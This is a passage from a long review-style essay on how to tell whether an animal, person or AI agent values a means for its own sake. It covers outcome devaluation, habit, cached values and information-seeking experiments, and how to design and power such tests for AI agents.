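*Contingency degradation* leaves the food as good as before but makes pressing pointless, because the food comes whether or not the animal presses. Suppose that in training, food arrives in half of the minutes in which the rat presses and never in the others, so pressing raises the chance of food by 0.5. The experimenter then adds free food, so that food also arrives in half of the minutes without a press. Pressing no longer raises the chance of food, so an animal that presses to get food should stop. An animal that has only learned that food tends to follow pressing will not notice any change, because food still follows as many of its presses as before.

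Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, treat indifference to such a change, like indifference to devaluation, as a criterion of habit. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. For the devaluation test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes before a ten-minute unrewarded session. On one day it drank the flavour it had worked for, and on another day a different flavour, to control for fullness. Mice that had spent two days on the final training schedule pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Mice that had spent seven days on it pressed about equally on both test days.

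The second test, called omission, was harsher than contingency degradation. A drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the count, so a mouse that never pressed got the most drinks. The mice that had trained longer pressed more and received fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, in a session with no drinks.

Omission penalizes pressing, like the closed trade in the token task. But the mouse has to learn the new rule during the test, whereas a devalued food has lost its worth before the test begins. A mouse that keeps pressing under omission may therefore just be slow to learn the rule.

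### The animal has to know that the end is worthless

Devaluation has a similar problem, which Balleine and Dickinson found when they tried to devalue sucrose with a single illness. Balleine and colleagues recount that thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in one session and were then injected with lithium chloride. Some of the rats tasted the sucrose again before the unrewarded test, and only those rats pressed less.

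Balleine and Dickinson suggest that the illness changes how sucrose will taste to the rat, but the rat learns of the change only when it next tastes some, a step they call *incentive learning*. Until then, it acts on the old value. Hunger works in a similar way. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. Some then ate their fill, but they still pressed the lever, now unrewarded, as often as the hungry rats did. They had eaten this food only while hungry, so they had not learned that it was worth less on a full stomach. Once the lever delivered food again, they stopped after a few trials.

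Rescorla found evidence that re-tasting is not necessary. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After a single illness followed one of the foods, they worked less for it, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues reconcile the findings by looking at how close each action is to the food. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose. Half the rats pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the others did the reverse. After one illness, the rats immediately cut back on the second action, but they cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sucrose again.

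The rats kept performing the earlier action even though it led to a drink that now repelled them, but they worked less once they had tasted the sucrose. The earlier action therefore had instrumental value all along, based on out-of-date information about the end. An observer who watched only that action before the rats tasted the sucrose could have concluded that they liked the action itself, or liked getting access to the next step. Anyone looking for terminal value could make the same mistake, because many means come early in a chain of actions.

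### Why continued work usually counts as habit

Some animals keep pressing a lever for food that they know is bad and would refuse if offered. Smith and Graybiel report that in Adams's early experiments, rats with moderate training worked less for a devalued food, but rats trained long past the point of learning the task kept working for it.

Researchers normally explain this as a *habit*, an action that a situation triggers regardless of the result's current value. Reward has strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rat presses even when it no longer wants the result. The persistence therefore doesn't show that the rat values pressing or anything that pressing immediately produces.

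Suppose we add a third agent, H (for habit), to the token task. Agent H has no values and just follows a rule to pick up any token it sees and trade it if it can. In training it earns 8 in every round, as agents I and T do. If the prize becomes worthless, agent I leaves the token, but agent H picks it up, just as an agent T with a large *w* would. Devaluation can therefore show that the means had instrumental value, but if the agent carries on, the result does not distinguish habit from terminal value.

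Unfortunately, training that always brings a reward also seems to favour habit. Bouton reports experiments in which rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was on. In one version, pressing brought food during about half of the tones and never during the others. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluing the food reduced pressing. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit.

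Bouton's group then compared rats that earned food during every tone with rats that earned it during only half of the tones, keeping the total number of rewards equal. The rats that always earned food formed a habit, and the others remained goal-directed. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to a behavior once its reward is fully predictable. However, when the signal was a lever sliding into the cage instead of a tone, rats formed habits under both arrangements. Still, if something similar holds for other learners, persistence is hardest to interpret in agents whose training always rewarded a means.

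Indifference to devaluation can also have causes other than long practice. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the 8-day group. The persistence after 2 days can't be a habit caused by overtraining. Persistence is therefore best taken as evidence that the present worth of the end did not control the action, without showing what did.

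### Continued work may also mean that the devaluation failed

If habits come from repetition, people should form them in the laboratory as rats do. De Wit and colleagues knew of only one experiment in which this had happened. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People trained for one day cut back on pressing for that snack, while people trained for three days kept pressing for it.

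Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same training effect, with at least 24 people in each group. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 2 practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the student so, and checked whether the student still pressed the pedal for that side. Another attempt used a loud noise instead of shocks, a third used a computer task that rewarded correct responses, and two repeated Tricomi's experiment. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five attempts.

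People do have habits, though. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, note that people who have to respond very quickly fall back on practised responses, and that the same people adjust to the new values when they have more time. People can apparently override a habit when they have time to think, so a test without time pressure will miss it.

Two later groups, led by Pool and by Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, even after a single day of training. The groups concluded that one day of the task was enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test, so they could have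 been saving it for later or trying to do well in the experiment. The test would count this as habit even though the person was acting towards a goal.

To check, they replaced the snacks with money. After training, they changed one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss, which people are unlikely to want for any reason. They analysed 107 people, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. Training length again made no difference, but this time most people stopped working for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who carried on, and some had misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's groups, they found that habit-like behaviour there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

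The earlier studies asked participants how pleasant they found each snack, and the average rating fell after the meal. An average can fall because a few people are sick of the snack, even if others would happily eat more. To draw a conclusion about one individual, researchers therefore need to check that individual. With rats, they usually offer the food and see whether the rat refuses it.

The effect of devaluation can also depend on how soon people must consume the outcome. Eder and Dignath describe an experiment in which people pressed keys to earn red or yellow lemonade. A symbol previously paired with one lemonade made people work harder for it. The experimenters then added something bad-tasting to one of the drinks. When people had to drink what they had earned right after each block of the test, the symbol no longer increased work for the spoiled drink. When they could take the drinks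 away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect in the first block but regained it in the second.

Weak devaluation is as much a problem for a claim of terminal value as for a claim of habit. If the agent still values the end somewhat, that is enough to explain why it keeps pursuing the means.

### Make the animal learn something new to get the means

A habit links a familiar situation to a practised action, so an animal can't have a habit of doing something it has never done. We can therefore test whether it will learn a new action that brings only the means.

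Research on *conditioned reinforcers* uses this idea. A conditioned reinforcer is a signal or object that rewards behaviour because it has regularly accompanied something already rewarding. In the usual experiment, as Rigoli describes it, a visual signal comes on shortly before food until a rat responds to the signal itself. The rat then gets a lever that turns on the signal but delivers no food, and it learns to press. The signal can therefore reward a new action, but the rat may be pressing because it expects food to follow, in which case the signal is only a means.

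Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) combined this experiment with devaluation in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. Their rats first saw a visual signal paired with sugar water. Next, the rats got sugar water together with lithium chloride and came to associate the sugar water with sickness. After that, they were given a lever that turned on the signal. If they had wanted the signal as a route to sugar water, they would have had no reason to press, but they learned to press anyway. The devaluation was strong enough to have an effect, since with repeated testing it eliminated the responses that the signal itself used to evoke.

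Habit can't easily explain this, because the rats had not pressed the lever during the earlier training, so no reward had strengthened a link between the lever and pressing. Whatever strengthened it now had to come from the results of the press, and the signal was the only planned result. This kind of test still needs a comparison, such as a second lever that does nothing or a signal that never came with food. Without one, we can't rule out that the rats press because they are restless or because any flash of light interests them. An animal may also want a signal for the information in it, which requires a different test.

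The same signal can look instrumental or independently valued depending on which behaviour the researcher measures. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) compared rats that approach the signal with rats that approach the place where the food will arrive. Devaluing the food reduced only the approach to the food's location. Rigoli concludes that a signal for food can be both a means to food and an incentive in its own right. Consistent with this, Burke and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, contributed to rats' efforts to obtain a signal when they wanted it as a means to food, but not when they wanted the signal itself.

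An earlier experiment by Holland and Rescorla (1975) suggests that a signal's effect can become even more independent of the food. They used *second-order conditioning*, in which a signal gets its effect from another signal and never accompanies the food. Some rats learned that a tone came before food. For others, the tone came before a light, and only the light had ever come before food. Holland and Rescorla then devalued the food, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by spinning them at high speed after they ate, which caused motion sickness. Rats that had heard the tone before food responded less to the tone, but rats that had heard it before the light responded as much as before.

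*Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) reviews the work that followed. Rats usually keep responding to the tone even after the light has appeared without food so often that they ignore it. The tone therefore seems to be linked to something other than the light or the food, perhaps the motivational state that food used to cause. But if the two signals come on together, or are very similar, the response to one tends to fall with the response to the other.

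Second-order conditioning is weaker evidence of valuing than Parkinson's result, because the researchers measured how rats reacted to the tone, such as by moving their heads or visiting the food cup. These reactions don't show that a rat would work to hear the tone. Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether rats will learn a new action to get a second-order signal after the food has become worthless.

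### Does the worth survive further experience?

Rigoli takes Parkinson's result as proof that the signal had become an end. The experiment does show that the signal's worth no longer depended on the current worth of the sugar water. But the rats may have been relying on a *cached value*, a stored estimate of how good something is, which an animal learns from past rewards and does not recompute when the reason for it changes. Such an estimate is still about what the signal leads to, but it is out of date.

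A common model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, makes the difference precise. Let *V* be the stored value of the signal and *R* the reward that comes with it. Each time the signal appears, *V* changes by

Δ*V* = α(*R* − *V*),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The stored value moves part of the way towards the reward the animal has just received.

Under this rule, *V* changes only when the signal appears. The signal was absent when the rats in Parkinson's study became ill from sugar water, so the illness did not change *V*. When the rats reached the lever, the signal still had the value it had gained in training and could reward pressing.

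Now suppose the signal keeps appearing but no food follows, a procedure known as extinction. If *V* starts at 10 and α is 0.2, *V* falls to 8 after one appearance, 6.4 after two and about 1.1 after ten. A cached value therefore decays towards 0. But if the signal also has a terminal value of 3, each appearance is itself worth 3 to the animal, so *V* falls towards 3 and is about 3.8 after ten appearances. The value that remains after long extinction is an estimate of the terminal value.

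The table gives predictions for an animal that knows the end has become worthless, assuming any terminal value is large enough to outweigh the effort.

| Why the animal seeks the means | Practised action | New action that brings only the means | After long experience of the means without the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental value, judged afresh | Falls | Does not learn it | Does not seek the means |
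| Habit | Continues | Does not learn it | Practised action fades |
| Cached value | Continues | Learns it | Stops seeking the means |
| Terminal value | Continues | Learns it | Goes on seeking the means |

On the evidence so far, conditioned reinforcers mostly behave like cached values. Rigoli reports that they gradually stop motivating choices when they keep appearing without the original reward. Second-order signals can also fade. Gostolupce and colleagues note that as a tone and a light keep appearing together without food, responses to the tone decline, and the tone can come to signal that no food is coming.

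Rigoli would still call these signals ends while they last, and argues that a cached value can become part of what an animal treats as rewarding. People can lose ends they once held, so fading doesn't strictly prove that a signal was never valued for itself. But if a signal loses its value once the food stops coming, that value evidently depended on the food, and cached value is the simpler explanation.

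Persistence during extinction is harder to interpret, because a slow learner can look like an animal with a terminal value. With a learning rate α of 0.01 instead of 0.2, a purely cached value of 10 is still about 9 after ten appearances. The experimenter has to continue until the animal's behaviour levels off, then check whether any of it remains.

Extinction can also hide a value without removing it. Animals that have stopped responding to a signal in one cage often respond again in a different cage, or after some time. These findings come from experiments on reactions to signals, and Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way. Until someone does, if an animal stops working for a signal, we should test it again in a new setting before concluding that the signal has lost its value.

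Money would be the most interesting case, but it almost never goes through extinction because people can keep buying things with it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that a signal becomes especially valuable if it has come with many different rewards, as money has. Experiments support this modestly at best. Rigoli suggests that the signal's value depends on the number of situations in which it has led to reward, and that storing one value for money saves the brain from working out each time what the money could buy. Nobody has tested this systematically. If it is right, animals would be least likely to recompute the value of means that have led to reward in the most situations, and a miser's love of money could be a cached value that nothing has lowered.

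## Test whether information is wanted when it cannot be used

Information, like money, helps in so many situations that a desire for it could be a cached value that nothing has lowered. But experimenters can make information useless much more easily than they can make money useless, by offering the subject early news of an outcome it can't change.

In the usual design, the subject chooses between two options. Both lead to a wait of a few seconds and then to a reward, which may be large, small or absent. With the informative option, a signal during the wait shows what is coming. With the other option, the signal means nothing. The signal never affects the reward. Classical decision theory therefore gives the information no value, and *Uncertainty and Denial* notes that people should be indifferent to it. Yet psychologists found almost 75 years ago that pigeons and rats would work for such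 signals, as Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) recount in *To know or not to know?*

### Monkeys, people and birds

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two macaque monkeys choose whether to find out early how much water they would get. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and received a drink about two seconds later. The drink was equally likely to be large (roughly 1 ml) or tiny (0.04 ml), whatever the monkey chose. One colour brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a random shape. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

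The monkeys might still have found a use for the information, such as getting their mouths ready for the water. In a second task, the researchers therefore added a later signal that always revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it came, which left time to prepare. The monkeys could now choose only whether to learn the size at once or slightly later, and they still preferred to learn it at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative colour.

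The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Neurons that responded to signs of more water also responded to signs that information was coming, and the response was stronger in the monkey that wanted information more. These responses don't settle whether information had terminal value, because the same neurons respond to anything that predicts a reward, including things valuable only as means.

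The monkeys gave up no water for the information. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would pay for it. Participants played a lottery with an equal chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. Before each result, they chose between two sets of five cards and spent 18 seconds watching the cards turn over. In the informative set, a black majority meant a win, while the colours in the other set were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted from the prize if the participant won. Participants knew that their choice could not affect the result.

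The 40 participants chose the informative set in 44% of trials. They usually took it when it was free and took it less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents, a quarter of the prize. On average they gave up 2.9% of their available winnings, while someone who always bought the information would have given up about 11%. Their choices did not change significantly over the session, so they were not just buying information until they had worked out the rules. But the session lasted only about an hour, which is a short time to extinguish a taste that a lifetime of useful information may have built up. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early.

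Birds give up far more food for information they cannot use. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes a procedure that Zentall, Stagner and their colleagues developed, in which a pigeon pecks one of two keys. One key turns red 20% of the time, and food follows in ten seconds. The other 80% of the time it turns blue, and no food comes. The second key turns green or yellow, and food follows each colour half the time. Pigeons prefer the key with the reliable colours, although it brings 60% less food. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes another version, in which the birds preferred a signalled 20% chance of ten pellets, an average of two, to a certain three.

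*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports the same preference in six starlings, which chose the informative option 99.9% of the time. When the researchers lowered its chance of food from 20% to 10%, the birds still chose it, losing 80% of the food they could have had. At 5% they chose it about three-quarters of the time, and at zero they stopped choosing it. The birds understood the signals, since when choosing between them directly, they usually picked the one for certain food over an uncertain one, and an uncertain one over the one for no food.

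### What the subject may be after

In all these experiments, the subject finds out the outcome within seconds whatever it chooses, so it is giving something up only to know sooner. It may value knowing as an end in itself, or it may find waiting in uncertainty unpleasant and value information as a means to relief.

A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty described 37 of Bennett and colleagues' 40 participants better than a model in which information has only instrumental value. But Bennett and colleagues point out that they could rewrite the model's penalty for uncertainty as a bonus for information without changing any prediction, so choices in their task can't show whether people dislike uncertainty or value information itself. As in outcome devaluation, an experimenter could try to tell these apart by making the wait less unpleasant by some other means and seeing whether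 people still pay for information.

A third explanation is that the subject enjoys looking forward to a reward. This needs an extra assumption, because early news is bad as often as it is good. Suppose the pleasure of waiting is proportional to the expected reward, and waiting for a certain win gives a pleasure of 1. An informed subject then gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.5, and an uninformed subject gets 0.5 every time. Information is therefore attractive only if good news adds more pleasure than bad news takes away. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* supplies this assumption by proposing that the surprise of good news boosts the pleasure of anticipation. Its model reproduces the choices of monkeys in a similar experiment.

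Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that the birds follow a foraging rule that works in the wild. A predator gives up the chase when it sees its prey escape, so it loses no more time after the bad news. If a starling ignores time spent waiting when it knows no food will come, the informative option appears to deliver one reward per ten seconds of waiting, however rarely it delivers food. The uninformative option, which delivers food half the time, appears to deliver one per twenty seconds. On this account the bird wants only food, and the signal has instrumental value because the bird misjudges which option brings more of it.

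The rule must also leave out the 25 seconds between trials. If we include them, a bird that could abandon unrewarded waits would get about 0.007 rewards per second from the informative option and 0.014 from the other. Preferring the informative option would then be a mistake even if the bird could use the information.

Several experiments help to separate these explanations:

- **Delaying the signal.** When Vasconcelos and colleagues moved the informative signal to the end of the wait, starlings chose the option with more food almost every time. The birds therefore don't want a reliable signal regardless of when it comes. But all four explanations can accommodate this result, because a signal at the end brings hardly any earlier knowledge, relief or pleasure, and saves no time.
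- **Removing the good-news signal.** Another group of starlings saw a signal only when no food was coming. They came to prefer the informative option as strongly as before, which counts against a special attraction to the good-news light. They could, however, infer good news from the absence of bad news.
- **Offering only bad news.** Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons show little interest in signals that clearly identify only bad outcomes. A pigeon that wanted information or relief should want these too.
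- **Offering a certain alternative.** Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017), in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, let pigeons choose between a certain small reward and an uncertain large one. If a signal announced wins, the birds kept choosing the gamble even as losses became more likely. Without such a signal, their preference shifted in the ordinary way. Relief from uncertainty can't explain this, because the small reward was certain.
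- **Varying the uncertainty.** In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain outcomes and 0.72 cents when the outcome was already certain. Uncertainty increased the price, but people paid about two-thirds as much when there was nothing to learn. A test that lacked the certain condition would have overstated the value of information.

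This evidence favours the view that pigeons choose informative options because good news attracts them. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, the evidence that animals value information itself is strongest in macaques, though several motives can operate together. Rats prefer informative options but stop choosing them when doing so means giving up too much food, which the original foraging rule did not predict. Goldfish learned what the signals meant but showed no preference for them, so learning to associate a signal with food isn't always enough to make an animal seek the signal. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* found that adults in a similar task mostly followed the rewards they had received, not the signals.

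People also seem to seek information for more than one reason. *Uncertain world* describes studies in which curious adults tended to seek information about arbitrary choices, while adults who found uncertainty hard to bear tended to seek information about coming rewards. Most of the experiments above concern coming rewards, so they may reveal more about discomfort with uncertainty than about curiosity.

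In *Why do we seek information about the future?*, Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026) propose the newest theory of why these preferences exist. They treat the value of information as an estimate of how much it would help with problems animals meet in nature. They find that human and animal preferences suit several of these problems at once, and devise new kinds of information that could distinguish between the competing theories.

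### Why selection might build in a value for a means

Even if animals value information for its own sake, evolution may have favoured this because information is useful. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to regard curiosity as innate. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring brings food or comfort. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. A conditioned reinforcer also loses its appeal once it is no longer paired with food, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal, as a terminal value should in the extinction test.

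Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had earlier proposed a framework for working out when selection should favour such a value. It has two levels. During its lifetime, an agent learns to earn as much as it can from its reward function. Over many lifetimes, evolution or a designer compares reward functions by how well the agents that learn from them do. The measure of success is *fitness*, which could be the number of meals an agent eats in its life. The *optimal reward function* is

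*r*\* = arg max*ᵣ* E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of an agent's life while it learns from reward function *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over chance events and over the environments the agent might be born into.

One candidate for *r* rewards only fitness, for example by giving the same reward for every meal. Since the search includes this candidate, the optimal reward function must do at least as well. The researchers wanted to know whether another candidate would do better, and what it would reward.

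In their boxes experiment, an agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the boxes. In one condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

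| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: best reward for eating alone | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best reward for eating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

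The best reward functions rewarded opening a box even if the agent did not eat. When food came late, agents with the best reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew the way to the boxes when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes was useful. Opening boxes was a terminal value for the agents with the best reward function, even though that reward function was selected because opening boxes helped them eat.

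Valuing boxes only for the food they lead to would not work as well here. Such a value is equivalent to an initial guess that boxes are good, and Singh and colleagues note that experience gradually erases such guesses. In this experiment, the value had to survive 10,000 steps in which opening boxes brought no food.

The size of the reward matters too. Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, drinking added nothing to fitness, but thirsty agents could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best one that rewarded only eating also penalised thirst. The ideal penalty was small, and a larger one kept agents drinking when they should have been eating.

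### The gain depends on the learner's limits

A third experiment concerned information more directly. A worm was hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared in another corridor. The agent could see the worm only on reaching it, and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. Singh and colleagues let the reward function include a bonus for actions that the agent had not recently taken in its current location. The best reward function gave this bonus nearly seven times as much weight as eating. Agents with this reward function ate 409 worms on average in 10,000 steps. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they kept returning to places where they had once found food.

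The bonus made up for the missing memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared such an agent with one that kept track of the corridors it had checked and planned accordingly. The second agent needed no bonus and ate about 50% more worms.

In a separate experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning at all, it moved at random and no reward function could help. With eight steps or more, it could always find a path to the worm, and rewarding only eating was optimal. The bonus helped only between these extremes, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward function that differs from its designer's goal.

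The framework describes a search over reward functions. Training a single policy on a fixed reward involves no such search, so the framework can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces a terminal value for a means. It does suggest that selection would favour such a value in agents that plan a few steps ahead but not far enough to see what the means is for. The value could persist even if an agent later learned to plan further, because its reward function would stay the same.

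## Design a test and work out what it can detect

Selection may favour a terminal value for a means, but an investigator has to test a particular agent to find out whether it has one. Part of this is easier with artificial agents than with rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an experimenter can copy a trained machine exactly. One copy can then be put in the changed situation and the other in the original, so any systematic difference between them comes from the change. Many agents choose partly at random, so the comparison has to cover repeated runs.

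### Five changes to the token task

In the token task, picking up a token costs 2 and the prize is worth 10. Suppose agent T has a *w* of 3. The table shows five changes that separate agent T from agent I if both know about the change.

| Change | Agent I | Agent T with *w* = 3 | Smallest *w* the test detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize becomes worthless; a token costs 2 | Leaves it (taking it: −2) | Takes it (+1) | Just above 2 |
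| The trade closes; a token costs 2 | Leaves it (taking it: −2) | Takes it (+1) | Just above 2 |
| A token costs 11; the trade is open | Leaves it (taking it: −1) | Takes it (+2) | Just above 1 |
| A second token costs 2, but there is only one prize | Takes one | Takes both | Just above 2 |
| A button also gives the prize, for 1 | Uses the button (9 against 8) | Takes the token (11 against 9) | Just above 1 |

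The last column shows how much agent I would lose by taking the token. An agent whose *w* exceeds that loss takes the token anyway, and one with a smaller *w* behaves like agent I.

Making the prize worthless corresponds to devaluing a rat's food, but it is often hard to do with a machine. Training uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, but the trained network usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. If the experimenter sets the reward for the prize to zero after training, the agent's inputs don't change, and even agent I keeps picking up tokens. The experimenter has to change how much the agent values the prize. If training included rounds in which the agent already had all the prizes it could use, the experimenter can start a test round that way. With a language model, it may be enough to say that prizes no longer count towards the task.

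Cutting the payoff link is usually more practical, because the link is a fact about the environment. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using a language model that moved through a grid drawn in text. In one layout, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. In another, the researchers removed the door and left the key in place.

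The experimenter can also weaken the link gradually. If trades succeed with probability *p*, agent I takes a token costing 2 only while 10*p* is greater than 2, so it stops when the success rate falls below 20%. An agent T with a *w* of 1 stops below 10%, and one with a *w* of 3 never stops. The experimenter can therefore estimate any *w* between 0 and 2 from the success rate at which an agent stops.

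*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version of this test with a second step. The experimenter first stops the means from affecting anything else, then changes how the agent can get the means and checks whether the agent adapts. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right over ice, which makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, so the mouse valued its position only as a means.

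The second step helps rule out habit. After closing the trade, the experimenter can put the token behind a lever that the agent can use but has never pressed to get a token. Agent H has no reason to press the lever, because its rule is for tokens within reach. Agent T presses it if *w* is worth the effort.

Raising the price of a token leaves the trade working, so the agent doesn't have to learn that the trade has stopped working. Agent I pays up to 10 for a token, and agent T pays up to 13. But a ceiling of 13 could also mean that the agent values the prize at 13 and the token itself at nothing. To tell these apart, the experimenter can measure the ceiling again with half a prize and with no prize. The ceiling with no prize is the agent's terminal value for the token. Agent T's ceiling falls from 13 to 8 and then to 3, while the ceiling of an agent that only values the prize more falls from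 13 to 6.5 and then to 0.

The surplus tokens must have no possible use to agent I. If one token in twenty is a dud, a spare raises the chance of the prize from 95% to 99.75%, which is worth 0.475 to agent I. A spare is also useful if the agent can save it for later rounds. Agent I should pay nothing for an extra token only when the first is sure to work and the second expires with the round, while agent T will still pay up to 3 for it.

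The easier test follows from the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024). An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended, so agent I and agent T both intend to get the token. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to guarantee the prize rather than the token.

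Raising the button's price can make the test much more sensitive without changing the price of a token. If the button costs 1.9, agent I saves only 0.1 by using it, so an agent that still prefers the token has a *w* above 0.1. But a higher price also means agent I must be more confident that the button works. At a price of 1, it prefers the button only if it thinks the button works more than 90% of the time. At 1.9, it must think the button works more than 99% of the time.

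### Setting the price and the number of rounds

At a price of 2, the worthless-prize test can't detect a *w* of 1, because agent T leaves the token just as agent I does. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) draw a similar lesson from animal research, that failing to detect a capacity doesn't prove the animal lacks it.

The test price therefore has to be lower than the smallest *w* that matters, which depends on the price of the means once the agent is deployed. If a deployed agent could get useless tokens for 0.05 each, a *w* of 0.1 would be enough to make it hoard them, and a test at a price of 2 would not detect a *w* that small.

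A different difficulty arises when Agent I loses almost nothing by taking a token, because small errors can then decide what it does. If it loses nothing, it has no reason to choose either way. Arghal and colleagues tested this last case by giving their model two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. Since the model might have favoured that path even without the key, they compared its choices with those it made on an identical grid with the key removed.

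We can estimate how many rounds a test needs if we have a model of the agent's errors. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each object a score and sets the probability of choosing object A over object B at

σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Equal scores give each option a probability of 50%, and larger differences make the choice more predictable. In the worthless-prize test, the score for taking the token is *w* minus the token's price, and the score for leaving it is 0. At a price of 2, agent I takes the token in 12% of rounds, an agent with a *w* of 1 takes it in 27%, and an agent with a *w* of 3 takes it in 73%. So when choices are noisy, even a *w* below the price makes an agent take the token more often, but the experimenter needs more data to detect the effect.

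Suppose the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling a *w* of 1 from a *w* of 0 at a price of 2 then takes about 105 rounds for each. A price of 0.5, halfway between the two values, reduces this to about 60. Telling a *w* of 0.1 from a *w* of 0 takes about 6,300 rounds for each even at the best price, because detecting a difference one-tenth the size takes roughly a hundred times as much data. These figures assume that one unit of worth changes the log-odds of a choice by one. Testing a more consistent agent would take fewer rounds.

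The comparison also needs a second object with a *w* of 0, such as a grey disc that never led to anything in training. If the agent gives up as much for the disc as for the token, it probably likes picking things up in general. The rounds should differ in layout, because repeating an identical round adds no information if the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation.

### The agent may still expect the means to pay off

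All these calculations assume that the agent knows what has changed. If it doesn't, agent I can behave exactly like agent T. Suppose agent I has made 1,000 successful trades when the experimenter secretly closes the trade. It began by considering every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and it assumes that the rate never changes. After *n* failures, it expects a token to bring

10 × 1001/(1002 + *n*).

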